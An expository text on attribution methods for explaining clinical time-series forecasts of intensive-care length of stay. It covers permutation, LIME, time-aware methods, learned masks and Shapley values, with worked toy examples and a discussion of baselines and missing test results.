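Feature permutation shuffles one variable among the patients, so that each patient gets somebody else's value, and measures how much worse the forecasts become. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, trace the method to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests. Averaged over $N$ patients, the score for input $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[L(y_n, F(x_n^{\pi,i})) - L(y_n, F(x_n))\right]$$

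where $y_n$ is the true stay, $L$ is the measure of error and $x_n^{\pi,i}$ is patient $n$'s data with the shuffled value of input $i$.

Suppose the four kinds of toy patient are equally common and every forecast is correct. Shuffling ventilation gives half the patients a different value, which makes their forecasts wrong by 4 days if their creatinine is normal and 8 days if it is raised. The average squared error rises from 0 to 20. Shuffling creatinine instead affects the forecasts only for ventilated patients, and the average squared error rises from 0 to 4.

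These scores are global attributions, so they cannot explain an individual forecast. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers, that a high score does not show whether higher values of the variable raise or lower the forecast. Because the scores depend on how close the forecasts are to the true stays, an input that changes the forecasts without making them more accurate can score zero. Some software uses the same name for a local method, which replaces one patient's value with another's and records the change in that patient's forecast.

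### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which changes many inputs at once. It makes altered copies of the patient's record. For each copy, it chooses at random how many inputs to keep, and which ones, and replaces the rest with neutral values. It then runs the network on every copy and fits a simple model to the results.

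Copies that resemble the patient should count for more, so each copy $z$ gets a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original record $x$:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

The width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight shrinks. Finally, LIME fits a linear model $g$ by minimising the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\left(F(z) - g(z')\right)^2$$

where $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which inputs the copy kept. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first choose a fixed number of inputs with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero.

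The toy patient with both problems has only four possible copies. The table assumes that LIME draws each copy equally often, that $D^2$ is the number of inputs removed, and that $\sigma = 1$.

| Ventilation | Creatinine | Network's forecast (days) | Weight | Linear model (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 10 | 1 | 9.71 |
| kept | removed | 6 | 0.37 | 6.79 |
| removed | kept | 2 | 0.37 | 2.79 |
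| removed | removed | 2 | 0.14 | −0.14 |

The fitted coefficients are 6.92 days for ventilation and 2.92 days for creatinine. No linear model can reproduce the interaction, and this one predicts a negative length of stay for the patient with neither problem. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the linear model fits the copies, which would reveal such errors.

The attributions also depend on the width $\sigma$. With a very small width, only the nearest copies matter and the coefficients approach 8 and 4, as in occlusion. With a very large width, all four copies count equally and the coefficients are 6 and 2. A user who reports LIME scores without the width omits a setting that can change creatinine's attribution by a factor of two.

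Two runs on the same patient can differ because each draws its copies at random. Suppose a run includes only three different copies of the toy patient. The coefficients are 8 and 4 if the missing copy is the one with neither problem, and 4 and 4 if it is the one with only raised creatinine. A real run uses thousands of copies, but 87 variables allow about $10^{26}$ combinations, so each run covers a different tiny fraction of them.

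Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights the copies by their closeness to the original. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) instead treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. With many inputs, the weights may even increase the noise, because most copies lack dozens of the patient's values and the few that are close to the original can dominate the fit. Fixing the random seed makes the numbers repeatable but no more accurate. Running LIME several times and reporting the spread is more informative.

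### FIT and WinIT

Occlusion, permutation and LIME treat a patient's potassium at 9:00 and at 10:00 as separate features with no order. Feature Importance in Time (FIT), which Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, developed partly for clinical data, instead follows the prediction as new observations arrive. It works on predicted probabilities and measures changes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The score for a set of variables $S$ at time $t$ is

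$$\text{KL}\left(p(y|X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y|X_{0:t-1})\right) - \text{KL}\left(p(y|X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y|X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\right)$$

The first term is the total shift in the prediction between $t-1$ and $t$. The second is the part of the shift that remains unexplained when only the new values of $S$ are known.

Suppose a network puts the chance of a stay beyond 7 days at 20% at 9:00 and at 60% once the 10:00 measurements arrive. The total shift, measured by KL divergence, is 0.38. If the new ventilator reading alone would have raised the chance to 50%, a shift of 0.02 remains unexplained, so the reading scores 0.36. If a new potassium value alone would have left the chance at 20%, it scores zero. A value that alone would have lowered the chance to 10% gets a negative score, because it moves the prediction further from the final 60%.

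FIT must fill in the other 10:00 values to find out what the network would predict from the ventilator reading alone. It trains a second network, called a generator, to predict measurements from the patient's past. It then draws several possible sets of values from the generator and averages the original network's predictions for them. FIT cannot explain TPC directly, because TPC outputs a number of days and no probabilities. FIT would suit a network that predicts whether a stay will exceed a threshold.

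FIT credits an observation only with an immediate shift. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, designed Windowed Feature Importance in Time (WinIT) for effects that come later. WinIT removes a variable from hour $a$ up to the hour of the prediction, $b$, fills the gap with a generator and records the change in the prediction, $i(S)_a^b$. It then repeats this from hour $a+1$ and subtracts:

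$$I(S,a,b) = i(S)_a^b - i(S)_{a+1}^b$$

When $a = b$ there is nothing to subtract, and the score is simply $i(S)_a^a$.

Suppose that a potassium spike at hour 6 raises a forecast by 3 days, but only at hour 8. Removing potassium for hours 6 to 8 changes the hour-8 forecast by 3 days, and removing it for hours 7 to 8 changes nothing, so hour 6 gets 3 days. Hour 5 gets zero, because removing hours 5 to 8 has the same effect as removing hours 6 to 8. WinIT then averages each hour's scores over a window of later predictions. With a window of three predictions, hour 6 has scores of 0, 0 and 3 and an average of 1 day. (Leung and colleagues define the method for probabilities, but the subtraction works equally well in days.)

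On synthetic data with a built-in delay, WinIT found the responsible spikes almost perfectly, while FIT and occlusion almost always missed them. WinIT's window has to be long enough to cover the delay, but nobody knows the delay in advance for a real patient.

### Learned masks

Mask methods use gradient descent to search for the combination of cells that is enough to produce a forecast. Removing one variable at a time cannot find that combination, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Because mask methods need the network's gradients, they would not work on XGBoost's trees. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes masking as the dominant approach to explaining time series and reports that learned masks have been more successful than adaptations of LIME and SHAP.

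Dynamask, by Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, gives each cell a number $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1 for variable $i$ at hour $t$. The altered record contains

$$m_{t,i}\, x_{t,i} + (1 - m_{t,i})\, \mu_{t,i}$$

where $\mu_{t,i}$ is the average of the same variable over nearby hours. A mask value of 1 keeps the measurement, and 0 replaces it with the average. Crabbé and van der Schaar also offer a version that averages only earlier values. *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024) uses such an average to explain predictions of drug-resistant infections.

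The network stays fixed while an optimiser adjusts the mask $M$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_e(M) + \lambda_a \mathcal{L}_a(M) + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_c(M)$$

The error term $\mathcal{L}_e$ is the squared difference between the forecasts for the altered and original records. Alone, it would favour a mask of all ones, which leaves the record unchanged. The area term $\mathcal{L}_a$ prevents this by pushing a chosen fraction $a$ of the mask values towards 1 and the rest towards 0. For a 24-hour TPC record with 87 variables, excluding the decay indicators, a fraction of 5% would highlight about 104 cells. The user can also search for the smallest fraction that keeps the error below a set limit.

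The smoothness term penalises jumps between neighbouring hours:

$$\mathcal{L}_c(M) = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sum_i \left|m_{t+1,i} - m_{t,i}\right|$$

If one variable has the mask 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 over six hours, the penalty is 5. The mask 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 also highlights three hours, but its penalty is only 1. Smooth masks are easier to read, but Crabbé and van der Schaar describe the penalty as a prior belief or a user's preference. Because the objective rewards smoothness, a smooth Dynamask attribution is weak evidence that the network depends on long episodes.

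The choice of replacement value affects which inputs a perturbation method scores as important. Dynamask can replace a value with the average of nearby hours, so it detects departures from a variable's recent level but can miss the level itself. If creatinine has been high all day, that average is equally high, so masking creatinine changes nothing and Dynamask can score it zero.

*Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) gives an example of the opposite mistake. A signal has regular, unimportant spikes, and averaging flattens one of them. Because the network has never received a record with a missing spike, its prediction may change, and the mask then marks the spike as important.

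Enguehard's method, ExtremalMask, trains a second network, $\text{NN}(x)$, to supply the replacements. This network can learn to put an ordinary spike where the old one was. ExtremalMask minimises

$$\lambda_1 \|m\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|\text{NN}(x)\|_1 + \mathcal{L}\left(F(x), F(\Phi(x,m))\right)$$

where $\Phi(x,m)$ is the altered record and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values. The first term keeps the mask small, and the last keeps the forecast close to the original. Without the middle term, the second network could simply copy the patient's data, and a mask of zeros would then preserve the forecast perfectly and explain nothing. The middle term pulls the replacements towards zero to prevent this. ExtremalMask has no smoothness penalty.

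Neither method divides the predicted days among the inputs. A mask value of 0.9 for ventilator pressure means the measurement helps preserve the forecast. It does not show whether the pressure made the forecast longer or shorter, or by how much.

### Patients who could not exist

An altered record may describe a patient who could not exist. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a model uses sex and pregnancy as inputs, and shuffling pregnancy makes it predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of retired children. In intensive care, occluding the ventilation input could produce a record of a patient who breathes unaided but has a ventilator pressure of 20.

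Training fits a network to real patients, so it doesn't constrain the network's forecasts for impossible ones. Suppose that ventilation and raised creatinine always occurred together in the toy network's training data. Its forecast for raised creatinine alone would then depend on incidental details of training. If that forecast were 2 days, occlusion would attribute 8 days to ventilation; if it were 9 days, occlusion would attribute only 1. Two networks that differed only in this forecast would give identical forecasts for every real patient.

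Hooker and Mentch tested the effect of this extrapolation in simulations with ten inputs whose true importance they knew. When all the inputs were independent, permutation ranked them correctly for neural networks and random forests. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, permutation ranked both above three others that were equally important, and often above one that was more important. Permutation still ranked the inputs correctly for linear models, because the simulated data followed a linear relationship that these models extrapolate correctly.

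More realistic replacements reduce the problem. Tonekaboni and colleagues draw the replacement from the variable's recorded values, so each value is possible but the combination may not be. Borgonovo and colleagues convert the data to a bell-shaped scale, predict the variable from the patient's other inputs, and shuffle only the prediction errors. They prove that the altered patients follow the same distribution as the real ones if a particular model of correlation (a Gaussian copula) describes the data. Hospital records full of yes-or-no codes may not meet that condition. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) extends learned masks with replacements that resemble other samples in the data.

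In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) compare three ways to remove a measurement from MIMIC data: deleting it, replacing it with the median of the training data, or replacing it with the patient's nearest value in time for the same variable. One of their tasks is predicting stays over 7 days. They prefer the nearest value because they consider it the most realistic, but it would barely change the record of a patient whose creatinine has been high all day.

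Realistic replacements can hide an input that the network relies on. If ventilator pressure already reveals that a patient is on a ventilator, any realistic replacement for the ventilation input is "ventilated". The forecast doesn't change, so ventilation scores zero even if the network relies on it heavily. Borgonovo and colleagues note that their restricted scores measure only the information that other variables do not contain. They also cite a proof that an unrestricted score, which draws replacements without regard to the other inputs, is zero only when the model ignores the variable. A developer who wants to know whether a network uses an input at all therefore has a reason to accept some impossible patients, but realistic ones are better for a clinician who wants to know what a measurement added to the rest of the record.

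## How do Shapley methods divide a forecast among the inputs?

Occlusion counts the interaction between ventilation and creatinine twice for the toy patient with both problems, because it removes each input only from the full record. Shapley methods also compare forecasts with and without an input, but do so at every stage of building up the record from the baseline. They use a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a reward among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs, and the reward is the difference between the patient's forecast and the baseline forecast.

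### The formula and its axioms

The toy patient has two inputs, so there are two orders in which to add them to a baseline with neither problem.

| Order | Ventilation adds | Creatinine adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation first | 4 days (2 to 6) | 4 days (6 to 10) |
| Creatinine first | 8 days (2 to 10) | 0 days (2 to 2) |
| Average | 6 days | 2 days |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to the 8 days that need explaining. For any number of inputs $n$, the formula is

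$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq U \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[F_{S \cup \{i\}} - F_S\right]$$

where $U$ is the set of all inputs and $F_S$ is the forecast when only the inputs in $S$ have the patient's values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before input $i$. For ventilation, $S$ is either empty or contains only creatinine, and each case accounts for half of the orders.

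Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list three axioms that a division of the whole reward should satisfy:

- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every set of other inputs get equal shares.
- Dummy: an input that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if a forecast is the sum of two others, such as days in intensive care plus days on the ward, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

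Only the Shapley value satisfies all three requirements. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and derived the same formula from a different requirement, consistency. Consistency means that if a network changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every set of other inputs, that input's share must not fall.

Integrated gradients are also complete and symmetric, but they give 5.33 and 2.67 days, compared with Shapley values of 6 and 2. The results differ because integrated gradients raise both inputs together along a straight line, while the Shapley value switches them on one at a time. The uniqueness proof covers only methods that treat each input as either present or absent, so it does not show that the Shapley split is better.

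### KernelSHAP

An exact calculation needs the forecast for every subset of the inputs. Two inputs have 4 subsets, and each additional input doubles the count, so TPC's 4,176 input values have about $10^{1257}$ subsets.

KernelSHAP estimates the values with the same kind of weighted regression on altered copies as LIME, but with different weights. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients are the Shapley values if a copy that keeps $k$ of the $n$ inputs has the weight

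$$\pi = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

The weight is infinite when $k$ is 0 or $n$, so the linear model has to match the baseline forecast and the patient's forecast exactly. In the toy network, this fixes the starting value at 2 days and the sum of the two shares at 8 days. The copies with one input have equal weights. Ventilation alone adds 4 days and creatinine alone adds none, so the regression assigns 6 days to ventilation and 2 to creatinine, the closest values to 4 and 0 that sum to 8.

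LIME gives more weight to copies closer to the original, whereas KernelSHAP gives equal weight to copies that keep only one input and copies that lack only one, and much less to those in between. The copies at these two extremes show most directly how an input affects the forecast by itself or when added last.

With more than a few inputs, KernelSHAP has to sample the copies. It usually samples 2,048 plus two for every input, which would be 10,400 for a TPC record after 24 hours. Such a small sample can produce errors. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared SHAP's results with exact Shapley values for models with yes-or-no inputs and a structure that allows exact calculation. Even the ranking of the inputs almost never matched.

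In an early application to intensive care records, Ho, Aczon and colleagues (2019) used KernelSHAP to explain an LSTM that predicts a child's risk of death, rather than length of stay, and updates the prediction every hour. Their paper, *Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network’s Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk*, used data from 9,855 stays at Children's Hospital Los Angeles. After the first hour, the network's 398 inputs were changes since the previous hour rather than the measurements themselves. Replacing an input with zero therefore meant that nothing had changed, which is realistic for a patient. Using zero also meant that each altered copy of the inputs needed only one run of the network, with no averaging over replacement values.

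The drawback of this replacement rule is that a steady input gets no credit, so a child on a high but constant dose of adrenaline gets a score of zero for the drug. An example in the paper, however, attributes 0.20 of a child's predicted risk to an unchanged dose, which the rule could not produce. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) identifies a further limitation. Ho and colleagues altered only the current hour's inputs and left the LSTM's memory of earlier hours unchanged. Their attributions therefore explain what the latest hour added to the risk, and the effect of the earlier record remains in the starting value.

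### TimeSHAP and DeepSHAP

TimeSHAP, Bento and colleagues' method, alters the whole sequence. It runs KernelSHAP twice, first treating each variable's whole history as one player, then treating each time step as one. For a TPC record after 24 hours, the first run would have 87 players and the second 24, instead of thousands.

TimeSHAP reduces the number of combinations by merging old time steps. Starting at the most recent step, it splits the record into an older and a newer part and computes the exact Shapley value of each, which takes only four combinations. It moves the split back in time until the older part's Shapley value falls below a chosen tolerance, then treats everything before the split as one player. If it merged the first 14 of 24 hours, 11 players would remain, with 2,048 combinations instead of 16.8 million. For individual cells, each of which is one variable at one time step,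 it computes separate values only for important variables at important time steps and groups the rest.

Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on a network that detects when a criminal has taken over a bank account. For sequences the network flagged as fraud, TimeSHAP could merge all but the latest 10% of events. It also gave a high attribution to the client's age, and an audit then confirmed that the network raised more false alarms for older clients.

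Old events may matter more in a hospital, where the reason for admission can affect the whole stay. TimeSHAP also applies its tolerance to the combined share of the older hours. If an early rise in creatinine added 3 days to the forecast and an early improvement in breathing subtracted 3 days, TimeSHAP could merge both into a group with a share of zero.

TimeSHAP explains one prediction per sequence, but TPC makes a new forecast every hour. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts TimeSHAP to networks that make repeated predictions, explaining each one using only the time steps up to that point. The paper applies the adapted method to intensive care patients at risk of drug-resistant infections.

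DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced alongside KernelSHAP, computes Shapley values for small components of the network, where they are easy to find, and combines them in a backward pass like DeepLIFT's. It does not sample subsets of the inputs. The toy network's switch has only one input, which is credited with the whole change in output, so the ratio is $\tfrac{2}{3}$, the same as DeepLIFT's. DeepSHAP therefore gives 5.33 and 2.67 days instead of the exact 6 and 2. On the rewritten toy network it happens to give 6 and 2, so it lacks implementation invariance, as DeepLIFT does.

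### Marginal and conditional removal

With a single baseline, removing an input means giving it the baseline's value. SHAP usually measures contributions against the average forecast over many patients instead, so it has to draw values for the removed inputs from the data. The marginal version draws them without regard to the inputs that remain:

$$F_S = \mathbb{E}\left[F(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

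Here $x_S$ holds the patient's values for the inputs in $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ holds random values for the others. The conditional version draws only from patients who share the values in $S$:

$$F_S = \mathbb{E}\left[F(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

Suppose a network forecasts $2 + 4v$ days and ignores creatinine, $c$. In the data, $c$ always equals $v$, and both are 0 or 1 with equal chance. The patient has $v = c = 1$, so the forecast is 6 days, 2 above the average of 4.

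| Known inputs | Marginal forecast | Conditional forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 |
| $v$ only | 6 | 6 |
| $c$ only | 4 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

In the marginal version, learning $c$ never changes the forecast, so ventilation gets 2 days and creatinine gets 0. In the conditional version, learning $c$ reveals $v$, so whichever input comes first gets the full 2 days. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 1 day, even though the network ignores creatinine.

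*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an example of the same form to argue for marginal removal. Janzing and colleagues argue that a network's inputs are the causes of its output, regardless of how the quantities they represent affect each other in the patient's body. Measuring the effect of a cause means setting it to a value and leaving the other causes alone, as marginal removal does. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it by assuming that the inputs were independent, which gives the marginal version. Janzing and colleagues think this approximation is correct and should replace the definition, and they wrote partly to stop others from changing the software to use the conditional version.

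The argument for the conditional version is that the data may support many networks equally well. A network that forecasts $2 + 4c$ days, or $2 + 2v + 2c$, would give every real patient in the example the same forecast as $2 + 4v$. The marginal shares for ventilation and creatinine would be 0 and 2 days for $2 + 4c$, and 1 day each for $2 + 2v + 2c$. The conditional shares would be 1 day each for all three networks. Marginal removal also requires forecasts for impossible patients, which carries the same risks as in occlusion.

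In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values, which they call interventional and observational, depends on the purpose. Their example for marginal values is a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They ranked each applicant's inputs by each kind of Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result is nearly automatic, however, because in a linear model an input's marginal share is exactly the amount by which the output changes when that input is set to its average.

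They argue for conditional values using the example of a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to drugs. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. Their model tended to rely on one gene from each correlated group, sometimes one that didn't affect the response. Conditional values spread the credit across the group, and ranking the genes by these values identified more of the 40.

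A developer checking whether a length-of-stay network relies on a diagnosis code that staff enter late needs marginal Shapley values. A researcher looking in the data for signs of a long stay might prefer conditional ones. Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model for most explanations, because the aim is usually to explain the model.

Conditional values are also much harder to compute. Kumar and colleagues note that an exact calculation requires a separate distribution for every subset of the inputs. Chen and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the data follow a multivariate normal distribution, which would fit hospital records poorly because they contain many yes-or-no codes.

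*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a third version, which sets an input to the patient's value and lets the inputs it affects change in response. If severe illness caused both ventilation and raised creatinine in the example, setting creatinine would leave ventilation unchanged, and the shares would be 2 and 0. If raised creatinine led to ventilation, the shares would be 1 and 1. The method therefore requires causal knowledge that hospitals often lack.

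*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two versions a source of controversy. Anyone who publishes SHAP values should therefore state which version they used. Naming the software may not be enough, because TreeSHAP, a fast method for models such as XGBoost, exists in both versions.

### Correlated inputs in practice

Marginal SHAP's independence assumption concerns how it draws the replacement values. Clinical researchers often encounter it as a brief warning that SHAP assumes independence. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe it as an assumption that features contribute independently to predictions, which is misleading because Shapley values include interactions, such as the 4 days that ventilation and creatinine add only in combination.

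Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, show how correlation between inputs can affect their ranking. They trained four types of model to identify people who had had a heart attack, using ten variables from 1,500 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The models were similarly accurate, but SHAP ranked body mass index third in one, seventh in another and last in the other two. Salih and colleagues take this as a reason for caution about SHAP, but each ranking may describe its own model correctly, since models can use correlated variables in different ways and still make similar predictions. No single ranking should therefore be treated as a list of what matters for heart attacks.

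Some developers remove near-duplicate variables before training. *A SHAP-based explainable multi-level stacking ensemble learning method* (Xu, 2025) compares four ways of selecting variables for a model that predicts long stays after a stroke. One of them drops redundant variables when their rank correlation exceeds 0.7. This prevents SHAP from splitting credit between two versions of the same information. But if a developer keeps creatinine and drops urea, creatinine's share also includes whatever the network would have learned from urea, so readers need to know which variables the developer dropped.

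### Objections to Shapley values

Kumar and colleagues argue that marginal and conditional removal both have serious faults. Conditional values depend on which columns the analyst includes. Suppose again that the four kinds of toy patient are equally common. For the patient with both problems, ventilation gets 3.5 days and creatinine gets 1.5. Now the analyst adds urea, an exact copy of creatinine that the network ignores. Ventilation's conditional share rises to 3.67 days, while creatinine and urea get 0.67 each, even though the network and its forecast have not changed.

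Marginal values would not change in this example, but they can be manipulated. Slack and colleagues, cited by Kumar and colleagues, built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the artificial records that KernelSHAP creates, so the attributions made the models look fair.

Chen and colleagues reply that each version is meaningful in the right setting, so having two is not a flaw. This addresses the complaint that there is no single correct version, but not the complaint about added columns. They found the same effect in their own data. In a model of five-year mortality that did not use body mass index, including it in the conditional explanation reduced the importance of the other variables.

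Kumar and colleagues also object to the additivity axiom, which they consider unhelpful for models that are not themselves sums. If a model multiplies two independent inputs that each average zero, a patient with values of 1 and 10 has an output of 10, and each input gets a share of 5. The shares would be equal whatever the two values were. Equal shares are defensible here, since setting either input to its average would remove the whole 10. But some readers will want to know which input would change the output more if it rose by one unit, and the shares do not show this.

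A share may not even show in which direction to change an input. Kumar and colleagues give the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. When $x = 1$, its share is +2, but the score is already at its maximum, so any change in $x$ would lower it. Similarly, if a treatment has a share of −2 days, more of it might not shorten the forecast further.

Huang and Marques-Silva make a more radical objection, which applies even when the inputs are independent. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of values that guarantees the prediction. In a hospital version of their example, a model predicts a long stay for ventilated patients with raised creatinine and for unventilated patients with an infection. For a ventilated patient with normal creatinine and an infection, it predicts "not long". The only minimal set that guarantees this prediction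 is ventilation and normal creatinine, so the infection is irrelevant.

If all eight combinations of the inputs are equally common, the average prediction is 0.5, where 1 means a long stay. The patient's prediction is 0. The Shapley values are −0.25 for ventilation, −0.375 for normal creatinine and +0.125 for the infection. The infection has a positive value because knowing only that the patient has an infection would raise the expected prediction from 0.5 to 0.75. A clinician could then spend time on an infection that does not affect the prediction for this patient or any other patient on a ventilator.

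*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones in yes-or-no models with any number of inputs. Relevance depends on which inputs guarantee the prediction, whereas a Shapley value measures how far an input's value moves the prediction from the average. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that this difference does not excuse the mismatch, because the mismatch can be extreme: an input that is essential to the prediction can have a Shapley value of zero, while one that plays no part in any minimal explanation has the largest.

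Critics have since narrowed their objection. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls the whole concept fundamentally flawed and suggests that some sets of inputs should not count. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problems only to the choice of $F_S$, not to Shapley's rule for dividing the reward. *The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes a replacement for $F_S$ and advises against using existing versions of SHAP where explanations must be rigorous.

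The proofs show that such failures can happen but don't establish how common they are in networks trained on patient records. The definition of relevance also suits a yes-or-no prediction better than a number of days. Almost any change to an input that TPC uses would alter its forecast by at least a few minutes, so nearly every input would count as relevant unless someone first decided how many hours apart two forecasts can be and still be treated as the same.

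## What do patient records do to an attribution?

Most of the toy calculations so far compared the patient with a reference patient without ventilation or raised creatinine. Hospital records seldom provide such an obvious reference. They also have gaps, reflect staff decisions as well as the patient's health, and grow every hour. All of this affects attributions, sometimes even when neither the network nor the patient has changed.

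### Choosing a baseline

The baseline for creatinine could be zero, the average value, a healthy value or a code that means "not measured". No living patient has a creatinine of zero. The average in an intensive care unit may be well above the healthy range because the patients are very ill. A healthy value makes sense for creatinine alone, but hardly any intensive care patient has healthy values for all 87 of TPC's hourly variables, so the network has had little training on such records. "Not measured" is common in real records, but it describes what the staff did rather than how the patient's kidneys were working.

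Rescaling the data can change what zero means. Rocheteau and colleagues rescale each continuous variable so that its 5th percentile becomes −1 and its 95th becomes 1. Zero is the midpoint between those percentiles, and for a blood test with a few extremely high results, most patients' results fall below that midpoint. For a diagnosis code, zero still means the condition is absent. A baseline of all zeros would therefore combine fairly high results on such tests with no diagnoses.

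Rocheteau and colleagues intend TPC's baseline of mean values to represent the absence of data, but mean values still describe a patient. About 54% of the eICU patients are men, so if the data code men as 1, the baseline patient is 54% male. The baseline also uses the means of the decay indicators, which track how old each result is. If staff measure creatinine once a day, its indicator averages about 0.17, which corresponds to a result about six hours old, so the baseline describes a patient tested quite recently.

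The table gives the Shapley values for the toy patient with both problems, whose forecast is 10 days, against three baselines.

| Baseline | Forecast at the baseline | Ventilation (days) | Creatinine (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem (0, 0) | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Already ventilated (1, 0) | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Average of the four toy patients (0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Switching to the already ventilated baseline makes creatinine the most important input, although the patient, the network and the forecast are the same. Integrated gradients and occlusion also give 0 for ventilation and 4 for creatinine here, so the change isn't a fault of Shapley values. The attribution from the first baseline explains why the patient is forecast to stay longer than somebody with neither problem, while the second compares the patient with others on ventilators. The second explanation is more useful in a unit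 where everyone is on a ventilator.

The average baseline is also a problem because the model forecasts 4 days for it, while the average of the model's forecasts for the four patients is 5. Attributions therefore add up to 6 days when the baseline is the average patient, but to 5 when it is a sample of real patients, as in expected gradients. Integrated gradients also give zero to any input that equals its baseline. If a patient's creatinine is exactly average, it is attributed no days, even if a healthy value would have shortened the forecast considerably.

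### Test orders and missing results

Doctors order tests for a reason, so whether a test was done can predict an outcome better than its result does. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 types of laboratory test in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of these tests, having the test was significantly associated with whether the patient was alive three years later. The researchers then built simple models from one test at a time to compare its result with its timing, such as the hour of the day and the interval since the previous test. Timing predicted more accurately than the result for 118 of the 174 tests where either improved the prediction.

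This happens with white blood cell counts. Among patients with a normal count from a test at 4 a.m., 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a normal result at that hour is weaker evidence of good health than it seems.

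Agniel and colleagues studied survival rather than length of stay, but for most tests, timing also predicted readmission within 30 days better than the result did. Their data included outpatients, and part of the effect arises because tests done at night are mostly from inpatients. Timing is probably less informative in an intensive care unit, where every patient is in a bed and staff run many tests on a schedule. It is still somewhat informative there, since *The Missing Indicator Method* (2022) found that flags for missing values improved predictions on tasks from MIMIC-III.

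What a missing value means depends on the variable. *Missingness as Stability* (2019) points out that sick patients are tested more often, so a missing value can be a sign of good health. It also notes that doctors order some tests only when they suspect a particular problem. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) gives the example of a finger sensor that measures heart rate but not blood pressure, so a missing blood pressure may only show which device staff used.

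A network that receives both a result and a flag can divide the credit between them. Suppose that $o$ is 1 if staff have measured creatinine in the last six hours, that $c$ is 1 if the result was raised, and that a network forecasts

$$\text{days} = 2 + 2o + 2oc$$

The baseline is a patient with no recent creatinine test, for whom the model predicts a stay of 2 days. For a patient with a recent raised result, it predicts 6 days, and the Shapley values are 3 days for the test order and 1 day for the result. One of the two sequences for adding these inputs includes an impossible record, a raised result from a test that nobody ran. For a patient with a recent normal result, the model predicts 4 days, and the Shapley values are 2 days for the test order and 0 for the result. A chart that sums both values under the label "creatinine" would show 2 days for this patient, even though their kidneys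 are healthy.

TPC's decay indicators play a similar role to the flag. Adding them improved the error measures of the pointwise-only version by 5 to 23%, and Rocheteau and colleagues suggest that up-to-date observations may be linked to deterioration. A clinician should therefore interpret a high attribution for a decay indicator as relating to the age of the result, not the result itself.

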